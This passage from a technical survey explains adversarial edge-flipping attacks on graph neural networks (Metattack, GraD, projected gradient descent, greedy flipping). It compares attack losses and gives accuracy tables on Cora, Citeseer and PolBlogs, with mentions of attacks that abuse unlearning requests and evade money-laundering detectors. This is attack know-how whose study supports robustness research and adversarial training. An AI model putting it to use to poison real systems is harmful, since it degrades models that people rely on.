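They called this a bias and added a term for the unlabelled nodes to the surrogate's training loss. The term encourages similar predictions for a node in the graph and in a randomly altered copy. The better version of the resulting attack, Metacon, lowered a GCN's accuracy to 63.9% on Citeseer and 75.3% on Cora, compared with 65.9% and 76.9% for Metattack. The gain is modest, perhaps because the victim also trains only on labelled nodes, which makes the links around them sensible targets. Projected gradient descent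 spread its flips much more widely and left accuracy on Citeseer at 73.3%, almost the same as on the clean graph.

Retraining also adds noise to the gradients. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, retrained a surrogate 500 times from different initial weights and recorded the gradients of two edges. The averages were about 0.004 and 0.007, but the two distributions overlapped, so a single training run could give the edge with the smaller average the larger gradient. Averaging over several surrogates would reduce the noise but multiply the computation. Their attack, AtkSE, instead adds a fraction of the previous step's gradient to the current one. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, however, AtkSE was weaker than Metattack on all four graphs.

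### Memory and running time

Metattack can add or remove an edge between any pair of nodes, so it needs a gradient for every entry of the adjacency matrix. It must also store the weights from every training step to differentiate through training. For n nodes, T training steps and |θ| weights, Zügner and Günnemann give the memory use as O(n² + T·|θ|) and the time for each meta-gradient as O(T·n²). They estimated that an ordinary graphics card could handle about 20,000 nodes.

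The full meta-gradient seems to need more memory than this formula implies. Yoon and colleagues measured 5.5 GB on the largest connected component of Cora, which has 2,485 nodes, but a dense 2,485 × 2,485 matrix of 32-bit numbers takes only about 25 MB. The software probably stores dense matrices for every training step, so memory would grow with T·n².

Zügner and Günnemann also proposed an approximation that adds up the ordinary gradients from all the training steps and treats the weights at each step as constants. It takes less computation and memory because it needs no second derivatives and no record of earlier weights. With a 5% budget, the version that combines both losses lowered accuracy on Cora ML to 79.3%, compared with 75.5% for Meta-Self, but it had almost no effect on Citeseer. They used a related version for PubMed, where it lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 83.6%. Training for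 fewer steps also saves memory. With 10 steps instead of 100, Meta-Self was weaker on Citeseer and PolBlogs but stronger on Cora ML, where accuracy fell to 70.3%.

None of this removes the n² term, and a single full matrix would take about 115 GB for ogbn-arXiv and 24 TB for Products. Yoon and colleagues attacked larger graphs by cutting them into subgraphs of at most 3,000 nodes and attacking each one separately. An attacker then can't add a link between two subgraphs, so on Reddit, a graph of 231,443 nodes, little more than 1% of the node pairs are within reach. Flipping 0.05% of the edges with Metattack reduced accuracy from 95.17% to 95.04%. Block-wise attacks, covered in a later section, avoid this restriction by considering a changing random subset of pairs from the whole graph.

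### GraD and the weight of misclassified nodes

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, argued that Metattack wastes much of its budget because of its loss. Let p be the probability that the surrogate assigns to a node's pseudo-label. By the chain rule, the gradient of the node's cross-entropy is

d(−ln p)/dA = −(1/p) · dp/dA.

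The factor 1/p determines how strongly each node influences the choice of flips. It is 10 for a node with p = 0.1 and 2.5 for a node with p = 0.4. With two classes, the model already misclassifies both nodes, yet the one further from being correct has four times the weight. Each successful flip lowers p, which increases the node's weight for the next step. In an example from Liu and colleagues, deleting one link lowers p from 0.7 to 0.2 at one end and leaves it at 0.6 at the other. The attacker should target the second node next, because the model still classifies it correctly, but the first node now has three times the weight.

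GraD, short for gradient debias, multiplies each node's loss by p to cancel the factor 1/p. This extra p is detached, which means that the software uses its value but treats it as a constant when differentiating:

d( −p_detached · ln p )/dA = −p · (1/p) · dp/dA = −dp/dA.

This is also the gradient of −p, so the attacker in effect minimises the sum of the probabilities. Without detaching, the derivative of −p ln p with respect to p would be −(1 + ln p), which changes sign at about p = 0.37. The attacker would raise p for every node where it is below that value.

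A loss that weights every change in p equally still weights nodes unequally, because softmax also affects the gradient. With two classes, a small change in the logit margin changes p by p(1 − p) times that amount. The table shows how strongly each loss responds to the margin.

| p | Factor 1/p | Cross-entropy, 1 − p | GraD, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
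| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Measured this way, cross-entropy gives the node at 0.1 only 1.5 times the weight of the node at 0.4, so the figure of four overstates a real problem. GraD gives the most weight to nodes near the decision boundary and little to nodes far from it on either side. Liu and colleagues observed the same pattern when they plotted gradient size against p on Cora and Citeseer. Geisler and colleagues had criticised cross-entropy on similar grounds a year earlier and proposed the tanh margin, which a later section compares with GraD's loss.

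### How much of GraD's gain comes from the loss

Like Metattack, GraD is a grey-box attack. The attacker uses the same linear surrogate to choose flips and retrains it after each one. The published formulas do not show a derivative through the training steps, but Yoon and colleagues list GraD among the attacks that use one. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN victim with a budget of 5%. The graphs used for these results include isolated nodes, which Zügner and Günnemann had removed.

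| Attack | Cora | Cora ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 84.0% | 69.9% | 95.4% |
| Meta-Train | 76.4% | 79.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% |
| Meta-Self | 75.8% | 76.2% | 60.4% | 75.8% |
| GraD | 71.4% | 75.0% | 55.8% | 69.5% |
| Gain over second best (points) | 4.4 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 6.3 |

GraD also came first at a 3% budget, by 1.6 to 5.0 points. Liu and colleagues then trained two other GNNs on the graphs poisoned at a 5% budget: GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GraphSAGE, which learns a function for combining the neighbours' features. GraD was the strongest attack in seven of the eight cases, with leads ranging from 0.2 points for GAT on Citeseer to 11.0 for GAT on PolBlogs. In the eighth case, GraphSAGE on PolBlogs, it lost to Meta-Self by 1.9 points. GraD took 513 seconds on Cora ML, compared with 533 for Meta-Self.

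Liu and colleagues published no separate ablation of the loss. The comparison with Meta-Self comes closest, because both attacks use pseudo-labels, the same surrogate architecture and greedy selection, though the surrogate's training settings may differ. On their code page, they call the effect of cross-entropy a "bug" in Metattack and warn that the momentum used to train the surrogate is relatively important.

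Other researchers have not always reproduced the gain. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction* (2024) ranks Metattack and GraD together as the most damaging poisoning attacks at small budgets. When Yoon and colleagues ran both attacks with their official code, GraD reduced accuracy on Cora to 76.8% and Metattack to 76.9%. Metattack was slightly stronger on Citeseer, and GraD led by 1.5 points on PolBlogs. Yoon and colleagues used only the largest connected part of each graph, but that does not explain why their results differ from those of Liu and colleagues, who reported a lead of 3 to 4 points for GraD on such graphs as well. On Citeseer, GraD's flips were also concentrated around labelled nodes, in almost exactly the same way as Metattack's.

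A cleaner test of the loss comes from Han, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, who exchanged only the loss inside Meta-Self. One alternative was the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, which is based on the margin. They also multiplied each node's loss by a weight that depends on its logit margin φ,

weight = a · exp(−b · φ²),

with a larger a for correctly classified nodes on Cora and Citeseer. The most important nodes are then the ones that the model only just classifies correctly. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN at a budget of 5%.

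| Loss inside Meta-Self | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.6% | 71.5% | 77.2% |
| CW | 72.8% | 64.4% | 83.7% |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 67.0% | 62.6% | 76.6% |
| Weighted CW | 69.7% | 60.8% | 83.2% |

The Cora result is good evidence that the loss matters, because the optimiser stayed the same, the baseline agrees with the 76.9% that Yoon and colleagues measured, and the weights lowered accuracy by a further 9.6 points. The gain on Citeseer is less certain, because the cross-entropy baseline is more than five points weaker than the one Yoon and colleagues measured on a graph of the same size. The weights made little difference on PolBlogs, where the CW loss was clearly worse than cross-entropy. Han and colleagues also searched for the values of a and b that made the attack strongest, so some of the improvement may come from tuning that the plain losses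 did not receive.

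## Projected gradient descent on the edges

Projected gradient descent (PGD) considers all possible edge flips at once, whereas Nettack and Metattack choose them one at a time. The attacker gives each flip a fractional value, adjusts the values over many gradient steps, and turns them into actual flips only at the end. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used PGD to attack a whole graph when other researchers doubted that continuous optimisation could work on discrete edges.

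### From flips to probabilities

Each pair of nodes gets a number p_uv between 0 and 1, which is the probability of flipping that pair (not a class probability, as in earlier sections). While the attack runs, the model makes predictions on a graph with edge weights

A_uv + (1 − 2A_uv) · p_uv.

With p_uv = 0.3, a missing edge gets a weight of 0.3 and an existing edge keeps a weight of 0.7. A GCN can process such a graph without any change, because a node's degree simply becomes the sum of its edge weights. The attacker now has to

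maximise L(p) subject to 0 ≤ p_uv ≤ 1 and Σ_{u<v} p_uv ≤ Δ.

This is a continuous relaxation of the original problem, and the budget now limits the expected number of flips. At each step the attacker moves all the probabilities along the gradient of the loss, with step size α, and then replaces the result with the nearest point that satisfies the constraints:

a = p + α ∇L(p), then p = the allowed point closest to a.

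Xu and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps, with a step size of 200/√t at step t. Geisler and colleagues later scaled the step size with the budget. Like Metattack, PGD needs memory that grows with n² unless the attacker works in blocks.

### The projection

The second half of each step is the projection. For given values a_i, the attacker looks for the p_i that minimise

½ Σ (p_i − a_i)², with 0 ≤ p_i ≤ 1 and Σ p_i ≤ Δ.

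If clipping every a_i to the range from 0 to 1 already brings the sum within the budget, nothing more is necessary. Otherwise the attacker adds a penalty η(Σ p_i − Δ) for exceeding the budget. For a fixed η, each entry can then be chosen separately. The derivative of ½(p_i − a_i)² + η p_i is p_i − a_i + η, which is zero at p_i = a_i − η. The solution is therefore

p_i = clip(a_i − η, 0, 1),

with the same η for every entry, chosen so that the sum equals Δ.

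Suppose a gradient step gives (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2) and Δ = 1. The entries sum to 2.2, which is 1.2 too much. Subtracting 0.3 from each would make the last one negative, and clipping it to zero would leave a sum of 1.1, still above Δ. Instead, we set the last entry to zero and reduce the other three, which sum to 2.0, until they sum to 1. Subtracting η = (2.0 − 1)/3 = 1/3 from each of them gives about (0.567, 0.367, 0.067, 0).

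With millions of entries, the attacker finds η by bisection. The sum never increases as η rises, so if the sum is too large, η must be higher. Here η lies between 0 and 0.9. The midpoint, 0.45, gives a sum of 0.70, which is too small, so η must be lower. The next midpoint, 0.225, gives 1.325, so η must be higher, and the third, 0.3375, gives 0.9875. Twenty halvings narrow an interval of length 1 to about a millionth.

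The projection preserves the differences between entries, except where it clips them. Dividing all four entries by 2.2 would also meet the budget, but it would leave every flip with some probability, whereas subtraction sets the weakest to zero. With subtraction, once the budget is full, a flip keeps its probability only if the gradient keeps raising it. This makes PGD unstable with some losses, as the next section explains.

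### Drawing a real graph

After the last step, Xu and colleagues drew 20 random graphs, flipping each pair independently with its probability. They discarded the graphs that exceeded the budget and kept the most damaging of the rest. In the example above, a draw contains no flips 26% of the time, exactly one flip 50% of the time, and more flips than the budget allows 24% of the time. With a large budget, nearly half of the draws can exceed it.

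The published algorithm keeps the graph with the best surrogate loss, but the version used in the paper's experiments keeps the one with the most misclassified nodes. This final selection needs no gradient, so the attacker can use the real objective.

Geisler and colleagues replaced the first of the 20 draws with the Δ flips with the highest probabilities. This guarantees at least one valid graph, and they found it made the attack stronger.

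### Relaxation error

A fractional graph can look more vulnerable than any real graph within the budget. Suppose the attacker may add one link to the six-paper graph, either 1–5 or 1–6. Papers 5 and 6 have the same features and the same number of links, so the two choices are equally good. The table shows the logit margin of paper 1.

| Change | Logit margin |
|---|---|
| None | 0.469 |
| Add 1–5 or 1–6 | −0.023 |
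| Add half of each | −0.079 |
| Add both (over budget) | −0.260 |

The relaxed attack adds half of each link rather than one full link because of how the GCN normalises edges. Half a link raises the degree of paper 5 by only a half, so the two half-links together have a weight of 0.365 in the first layer, compared with 0.333 for one full link. No real graph within the budget reaches a margin of −0.079. If the margin were 0.05 higher in every row, the model would misclassify paper 1 on the fractional graph but classify it correctly after any single added link.

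Interactions between flips cause a further error. Either link alone lowers the margin by 0.492, but once one has been added, the other lowers it by only another 0.237. The gradient for one edge measures the effect of a small change while all other edges stay the same. PGD recomputes the gradients at every step, so it partly accounts for interactions, but it still stores a separate probability for each pair. Two probabilities of 0.5 cannot represent "one of these links, but not both", because independent draws would add both links a quarter of the time and neither link another quarter. Twenty draws are enough for two links, but they cover very few of the combinations when hundreds of flips have fractional probabilities.

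Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the relaxation error. An attacker can do so by comparing the loss on the fractional graph with the loss on the final one.

### Sigmoid weights instead of a projection

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) handled the constraints differently in *Attack by Unlearning*. Their attacker adds new nodes to the training graph and later asks the model's owner to delete them, as privacy laws allow users to do. The owner then applies approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained weights to remove the influence of the deleted data without retraining the model. The attacker chooses the new nodes' features and links so that this adjustment damages the model.

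Each possible link of a new node has a variable x that can take any value, and its weight is

sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. The attacker can therefore take ordinary gradient steps on x without any projection. At the end, each new node keeps its B strongest links, where B is its own budget.

Zhang and colleagues argue that standard PGD erases small updates because it rounds the edges at every step. If a gradient step raises an edge from 0 to 0.2, rounding returns it to 0, and the next step has to start again. This is a fair objection to repeated rounding, but the attack of Xu and colleagues projects onto fractional values and rounds only once. A milder version of the objection does apply to their attack, because projection can also erase earlier updates, as it did when it moved the fourth entry from 0.2 to 0 in the projection example. The variable x, by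 contrast, accumulates all of its updates.

The disadvantage is that the search does not enforce the budget. A variable of zero gives a link a weight of 0.5, so if the variables start near zero, a new node in Cora begins with a total link weight of around 1,350, although it may keep only five links. Unless the search pushes most weights close to zero, the final rounding changes the graph drastically. The sigmoid also flattens at both ends, so weights near 0 or 1 change little with further steps.

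The complete attack sharply reduced a GCN's accuracy when the owner used an unlearning method called GIF. With new nodes equal to 5% of the graph and five links for each, accuracy fell from 73.8% before unlearning to 20.7% after it on Citeseer, and from 81.6% to 61.0% on Cora. But Zhang and colleagues compared whole attacks with one another, so these results do not show whether the sigmoid works better than a projection.

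### The experiments of 2019

Xu and colleagues tested PGD with two losses. One was cross-entropy. The other was a version of the CW loss, which comes from attacks on image classifiers. For a node with true class y and class probabilities Z, the attacker minimises

max( Z_y − max over c ≠ y of Z_c, −κ ).

This is the probability margin with a floor at −κ, so the attacker gains nothing by increasing the wrong class's lead beyond κ.

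The budget was 5% of the edges, and the attacker used pseudo-labels for the test nodes. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN with fixed weights. The greedy attack is Meta-Self without retraining.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DICE | 81.1% | 70.2% |
| Meta-Self | 77.3% | 68.8% |
| Greedy | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| PGD, CW | 72.2% | 62.9% |

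Meta-Self is at a disadvantage here because its flips are meant to damage a model during training. The greedy attack is the fairer comparison, and PGD with cross-entropy beat it by 2.8 points on Cora and 1.4 on Citeseer. Switching from cross-entropy to CW loss made less difference and helped on only one of the two graphs.

Xu and colleagues proposed a min-max attack for a model that retrains. It alternates between 20 gradient steps that train the weights on the current fractional graph and a PGD step on the edges. Unlike Metattack, it treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient for the edges. On the retrained model, the version with cross-entropy reduced accuracy on Cora to 69.2%, compared with 70.4% for Meta-Self. On Citeseer, Meta-Self reduced accuracy to 60.3% and the better min-max version to 60.4%. Xu and colleagues warned that this comparison is not quite fair, because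 the alternating procedure may leave the weights poorly trained, which would lower accuracy by itself.

They also used PGD to train a more robust GCN, and presented this as the first optimisation-based adversarial training for GNNs. Each round runs 20 PGD steps against the current model, then takes one gradient step to improve the weights on the attacked graph, whose edges stay fractional. This reverses the order of the min-max attack, in which the model is updated in response to the attack. Training took 1,000 rounds, compared with 200 for an ordinary GCN.

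This training raised accuracy under a PGD attack with a 5% budget from 72.0% to 78.0% on Cora and from 64.0% to 67.8% on Citeseer, with no loss on the clean graphs. But the protection depended heavily on the budget used in training. The Cora model trained with a 5% budget had an accuracy of 67.9% under a 10% attack, hardly better than the 67.3% of an ordinary GCN. Training with a 20% budget reduced accuracy on the clean graph to 78.7%, and that model reached only 73.5% under a 5% attack. Xu and colleagues suggested 10% as a compromise. Later work on adversarial training, covered in another section, changed both the attack and how the model was tested.

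### Greedy gradient flipping

The usual alternative to PGD is to flip edges greedily by gradient. The attacker scores and flips node pairs one at a time, as in Metattack, but without retraining the model. Papers on graph attacks often call this FGSM, although the original FGSM for images changes all pixels in a single step.

A greedy attacker always works with a real graph, so there is nothing to round at the end. But the gradient can be a poor estimate of a whole flip's effect, as it was in the Nettack experiments, and the attacker must commit to each flip before knowing which others will follow. PGD can later lower the probability of a flip that turns out to be less useful. With a budget of 10% of the edges, greedy flipping needs 798 gradient computations on Cora ML and more than 116,000 on ogbn-arXiv, while the number of PGD steps does not depend on the budget.

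Geisler and colleagues ran both optimisers with the same losses, which separates the effect of the optimiser from that of the loss. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN under attack with a 10% budget. The tanh margin is their own loss, which the next section explains. Their CW loss uses logits.

| Loss | Cora ML, greedy | Cora ML, PGD | Citeseer, greedy | Citeseer, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
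| Logit margin | 69.6% | 73.3% | 60.0% | 63.4% |
| CW | 70.9% | 75.1% | 60.2% | 65.4% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% | 56.9% | 59.4% |

PGD lowers accuracy more than greedy flipping only with cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues also used cross-entropy in their greedy baseline, so their result does not show that PGD is better in general. With the other three losses, greedy flipping lowers accuracy by 0.9 to 5.2 points more than PGD does. Relaxation error may explain part of this gap, and the interaction between the projection and the loss may explain another part. The choice of loss matters more here than the choice of optimiser. Replacing cross-entropy with the tanh margin strengthens the greedy attack by about 8 points on both graphs, and PGD by about 5 to 6.

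## Which nodes each attack loss spends the budget on

Replacing cross-entropy with the tanh margin strengthened both greedy flipping and PGD in the comparison above. The reason lies in how a global attacker divides a shared budget among nodes. With two classes, each loss depends on a node only through its logit margin m, so the gradient for one edge is

dL/dA_uv = Σ_i (dL/dm_i) · (dm_i/dA_uv).

The sum runs over all attacked nodes i. The graph and the model determine dm_i/dA_uv, how far the edge moves each node's margin. The loss determines dL/dm_i, which acts as a weight on the node. If the attacker targets a single node, the sum has one term, whose weight can't change the ranking of the edges unless it is zero. In a global attack, the weights determine which nodes the attacker targets, and Geisler and colleagues compared seven losses on this basis.

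### The seven losses

Let y be a node's true class, c the wrong class with the highest logit, and m = z_y − z_c the margin between their logits. Let p and q be the model's probabilities for y and c. The attacker maximises the average of one attack loss over the attacked nodes.

| Loss | Formula for one node |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln p |
| Margin | −m |
| Carlini–Wagner (CW) | min(−m, 0) |
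| Non-target cross-entropy (NCE) | ln q |
| ELU margin | −m if m ≥ 0, otherwise 1 − e^m |
| Masked cross-entropy (MCE) | −ln p if the node is correctly classified, otherwise left out |
| Tanh margin | −tanh(m) |

The CW loss is the margin loss capped at zero. NCE increases with the probability of the most likely wrong class, whereas cross-entropy increases as the probability of the true class falls. The ELU margin, named after the exponential linear unit (a smooth variant of the ReLU), equals the margin loss for correctly classified nodes and levels off at 1 for misclassified ones. MCE is cross-entropy averaged over only the correctly classified nodes, a set the attacker updates during the attack. The tanh margin levels off at −1 for confident correct predictions and at 1 for confident wrong ones.

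### Three nodes and their weights

Suppose a two-class model gives three nodes true-class probabilities of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.05, so their logit margins are 2.20, 0.20 and −2.94. The model classifies the first node correctly with confidence, the second correctly but only barely, and the third incorrectly. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy should target the second node. The table shows the size of each loss's derivative with respect to the logit margin. It also includes the probability p, which Liu and colleagues minimise in GraD.

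| Loss | p = 0.90 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CW | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NCE | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| ELU margin | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| MCE, before averaging | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Tanh margin | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| GraD's p | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Cross-entropy gives 63% of the total weight to the node that is already wrong, while the tanh margin gives 94% to the node near the boundary. Each loss still ranks the same node first if we calculate the effect of a whole flip instead of a derivative. Suppose one flip can lower any one of the three margins by 1. Cross-entropy would rise by 0.16 for the first node, 0.57 for the second and 0.97 for the third, so the attacker would choose the third, and accuracy would stay the same because that node is already wrong. The tanh margin would rise by 0.14, 0.86 and 0.005, so the attacker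 would choose the second and cause a new error.

GraD's p and the tanh margin both favour the middle node, and with two classes they are the same curve at different scales. Here p = σ(m), where σ is the sigmoid function, and

tanh(m) = 2σ(2m) − 1.

The tanh margin is therefore equivalent to GraD's loss on a model with doubled logits. The factor of 2 and the constant −1 do not affect which nodes the attacker prefers, but doubling the logits makes the preference sharper. The tanh margin gives the node at 0.55 about 20 times the weight of the node at 0.90, while p gives it less than 3 times the weight. With more than two classes the curves differ, because p depends on all the wrong classes and the tanh margin depends only on the strongest one. Geisler and colleagues did not test p, so their results do not show which scale works better.

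The scale of the logits can greatly change the weights under the tanh margin. If we multiply all the logits by five, every prediction stays the same, but these weights change to about 0.000000001, 0.42 and practically zero. The middle node now has over 300 million times the weight of the confident one. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh of the confident node's new margin rounds to exactly 1, so software that computes the derivative as 1 − tanh² returns zero. The attacker then gets no gradient for that node, even if a few flips would change its prediction. The weights under the margin and CW losses do not depend on the scale.

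### What a loss for global attacks should reward

Geisler and colleagues turned the preference for the middle node into formal requirements. Let ψ be the probability margin and g(ψ) the derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's logit. This derivative is negative when lowering that logit helps the attacker. Their Definition 1 has two conditions:

(I) g(ψ) = 0 for ψ < 0

(II) g(ψ₀) < g(ψ₁) for any 0 < ψ₀ < ψ₁

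Condition (I) means that the attacker has no incentive to keep attacking a node once it is misclassified. Condition (II) means that, among correctly classified nodes, the incentive is greatest for those close to the decision boundary.

Definition 2 is a relaxed version that lets the attacker push a node some distance past the boundary:

(A) the loss stays finite as ψ approaches −1

(B) g(ψ₀) < g(ψ₁) < 0 for any 0 < ψ₀ < ψ₁ < 1 and for any −1 < ψ₁ < ψ₀ < 0

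Condition (A) limits how much an attacker can gain by making a wrong prediction more confident. Condition (B) applies the preference for nodes near the decision boundary to both sides and requires the derivative to stay negative.

The table follows Geisler and colleagues' own assessment, with one change.

| Loss | (I) | (II) | (A) | (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | no | yes | no | partly |
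| Margin | no | no | no | no |
| CW | yes | no | yes | no |
| NCE | partly | no | yes | partly |
| ELU margin | partly | no | yes | partly |
| MCE | yes | two classes only | yes | partly |
| Tanh margin | partly | yes | yes | yes |

The derivative of NCE with respect to the true class's logit is −p, so the weight it gives a node increases with the model's confidence. This agrees with the paper's description of NCE as a loss that favours high-confidence nodes, but the paper also lists NCE as satisfying condition (II), which the derivative contradicts.

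MCE can fail condition (II) when there are more than two classes. Suppose the model gives one node a probability of 0.30 for the true class and 0.10 for each of seven others, and gives another node 0.45 for the true class and 0.44 for the strongest wrong one. The second node is much closer to the boundary, with a probability margin of 0.01 compared with 0.20. But MCE weights nodes by 1 − p, so it gives the second node less weight, 0.55 compared with 0.70. The tanh margin gives the second node more weight, almost 1 compared with 0.36. The tanh margin can also fail the condition, because it uses the logit margin, which can rank nodes differently from ψ.

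The definitions also assume that the attacker cares about accuracy. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, attacked models that detect money laundering in transaction networks. They stated the attacker's objective as the 0/1 loss, but measured the damage with PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, and chose the final attacked graph by the same measure. PR-AUC depends on how the model ranks the accounts, not on whether each score crosses a threshold. A criminal account with a score of 0.45 is misclassified at a threshold of 0.5, but if every honest account scores below 0.3, it still ranks above all of them and the error doesn't affect PR-AUC. An attacker who wants to lower PR-AUC may therefore have reason to keep pushing a node's score after it crosses the threshold, which condition (I) rules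 out.

### When attacking the easiest nodes is optimal

Proposition 1 of Geisler and colleagues connects Definition 1 to accuracy. It concerns an attacker who goes through the nodes one at a time, starting with the one that has the most negative derivative, until the budget runs out. Under two assumptions, this attacker causes as many errors as possible if the loss satisfies (I) and (II).

Assumption 1 is that the attacked nodes are independent, meaning that their receptive fields do not overlap. A node's receptive field is the part of the graph that can influence its prediction. Assumption 2 is that the number of flips needed to change a node's prediction depends only on its margin:

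Δ_i = g̃(|ψ_i|), where g̃ is an increasing, non-negative function.

The proof uses an exchange argument. If an optimal set of attacked nodes includes a node that needs more flips than one left out, swapping the two keeps the number of errors the same and does not increase the total number of flips. Repeating this gives a set made up of the nodes that need the fewest flips, which are the ones with the smallest positive margins. Conditions (I) and (II) ensure that the attack targets exactly these nodes first. For example, if four nodes need 1, 2, 3 and 5 flips and the budget is 6, an attacker who starts with the node that needs the fewest flips causes three errors, while one who starts with the node that needs the most causes only two.

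Neither cross-entropy nor the CW loss has this guarantee. In the worst case, an attacker who uses cross-entropy spends the entire budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. With the CW loss, the attacker may spend it on nodes that the model classifies with high confidence, without changing any predictions.

Both assumptions are simplifications. One link can affect several nodes. For example, linking papers 2 and 5 in the six-paper graph lowered the margin of paper 1. Geisler and colleagues argue that such overlaps matter less when the graph is large and the budget small, since each receptive field is then a tiny part of the graph. This seems reasonable for Products, but less so for a 10% budget on Cora ML.

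Assumption 2 ignores node degrees, although a node with 50 links and a small margin may take more flips to misclassify than a node with two links and a larger margin. Geisler and colleagues also give a version of the proposition in which the number of flips needed only has to increase with the margin on average. On Cora ML, a single flip was enough for each of the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins. An attack with a small budget may therefore only need to target these nodes, in any order.

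A real gradient attack also differs from the attacker in the proposition, because it ranks edges instead of nodes. An edge's score combines the node's weight with the edge's effect on the node's margin, so an edge with a very large effect on a confident node can outrank one with a small effect on a borderline node. The proposition shows that preferring borderline nodes is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that PGD or greedy flipping will find the best attack.

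### Where the flips went

To see which nodes an attack targets, Geisler and colleagues used a one-layer GCN on a directed graph, where each edge flip affects only the node the edge points to. With a budget of 1% of the edges on PubMed, PGD with cross-entropy used much of its budget on nodes that were already misclassified before the attack. With the tanh margin, it concentrated on nodes near the decision boundary. With the CW loss, it spread the flips over the correctly classified nodes, roughly in proportion to how many nodes had each margin. The pattern was similar on the other graphs. On Citeseer, many of the nodes attacked with cross-entropy had a probability margin close to −1, which means the model already gave a wrong class a probability near 1.

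On Cora ML, PubMed and ogbn-arXiv, cross-entropy rose throughout the attack, while accuracy fell during the first steps and then returned almost to its original level. The projection can explain this recovery. Early on, the attacker can raise the weights of many flips at once, but once the budget is full, raising some weights lowers others. Under cross-entropy, nodes that are already misclassified have the largest gradients, so their flips gradually displace the flips that had caused borderline nodes to be misclassified.

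The effects were weaker with two or three layers and undirected edges, where each flip affects several nodes. In this setting, attacks with cross-entropy and the tanh margin also reached confident nodes. With larger budgets, the choice of loss had less effect on which nodes the attacks targeted.

### Why flipped nodes can flip back

MCE satisfies condition (I) and worked very well with greedy flipping, but with PGD it was hardly better than ordinary cross-entropy. Geisler and colleagues partly attribute the weak PGD result to how condition (I) interacts with the projection. Once the model misclassifies a node, the node stops contributing a gradient, but the projection keeps subtracting η from the weights of the flips that caused the error. Those weights fall until the model classifies the node correctly again and the gradient returns.

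In a small example of the cycle, flips a and b compete for a budget of 1, and each affects a different node. The model misclassifies a node when the weight of its flip exceeds 0.58. Each gradient step adds 0.3 to the weight of flip a and 0.2 to that of flip b, but only while the flip's node is still correctly classified, as with the CW loss.

| Weights of a and b | Node of flip a | After the gradient step | η | After the projection |
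|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40 | misclassified | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | correct | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | correct | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.60, 0.40 |

The last row returns to the starting point, so the attack repeats this cycle without converging and succeeds at only one step in three. With the tanh margin, a node just past the boundary still has a weight close to 1. If both nodes are near the boundary, the first step would change the flip weights from (0.60, 0.40) to about (0.90, 0.60) before the projection and (0.65, 0.35) after it, so the attacker would strengthen flip a instead of losing it. In the experiments, accuracy under the CW loss on PubMed started to oscillate around 70% after about 25 steps.

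Greedy flipping has no projection to undo earlier flips, so a zero gradient simply frees the attacker to move on to another node.

Relaxation error is another reason for PGD to push nodes a safe distance past the boundary, since rounding the relaxed edges to discrete ones can undo a narrow misclassification. Definition 2 therefore allows a gradient beyond the boundary but requires the loss to level off.

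MCE can also mislead an attacker who uses it to monitor progress. For the three nodes above, it is the average of 0.105 and 0.598, or about 0.35. If the attacker flips the second node, that node drops out of the average and MCE falls to 0.105. An attacker who kept the graph with the highest MCE could therefore discard the better attack.

### Accuracy under each loss

The next table shows the accuracy of an ordinary GCN on Cora ML at each attack budget, given in the column headings as a percentage of the edges. Without an attack, the accuracy is 82.7%.

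| Loss | Greedy, 1% | Greedy, 10% | Greedy, 25% | PGD, 1% | PGD, 10% | PGD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.4% | 73.6% | 66.0% | 81.5% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Margin | 81.3% | 69.6% | 55.5% | 81.6% | 73.3% | 60.1% |
| CW | 81.4% | 70.9% | 56.8% | 81.8% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| NCE | 81.8% | 73.1% | 60.9% | 82.1% | 76.9% | 66.7% |
| ELU margin | 81.4% | 69.3% | 53.5% | 81.6% | 74.2% | 63.1% |
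| MCE | 79.5% | 64.1% | 50.9% | 80.8% | 73.6% | 66.0% |
| Tanh margin | 80.1% | 65.3% | 54.1% | 79.7% | 66.2% | 53.7% |

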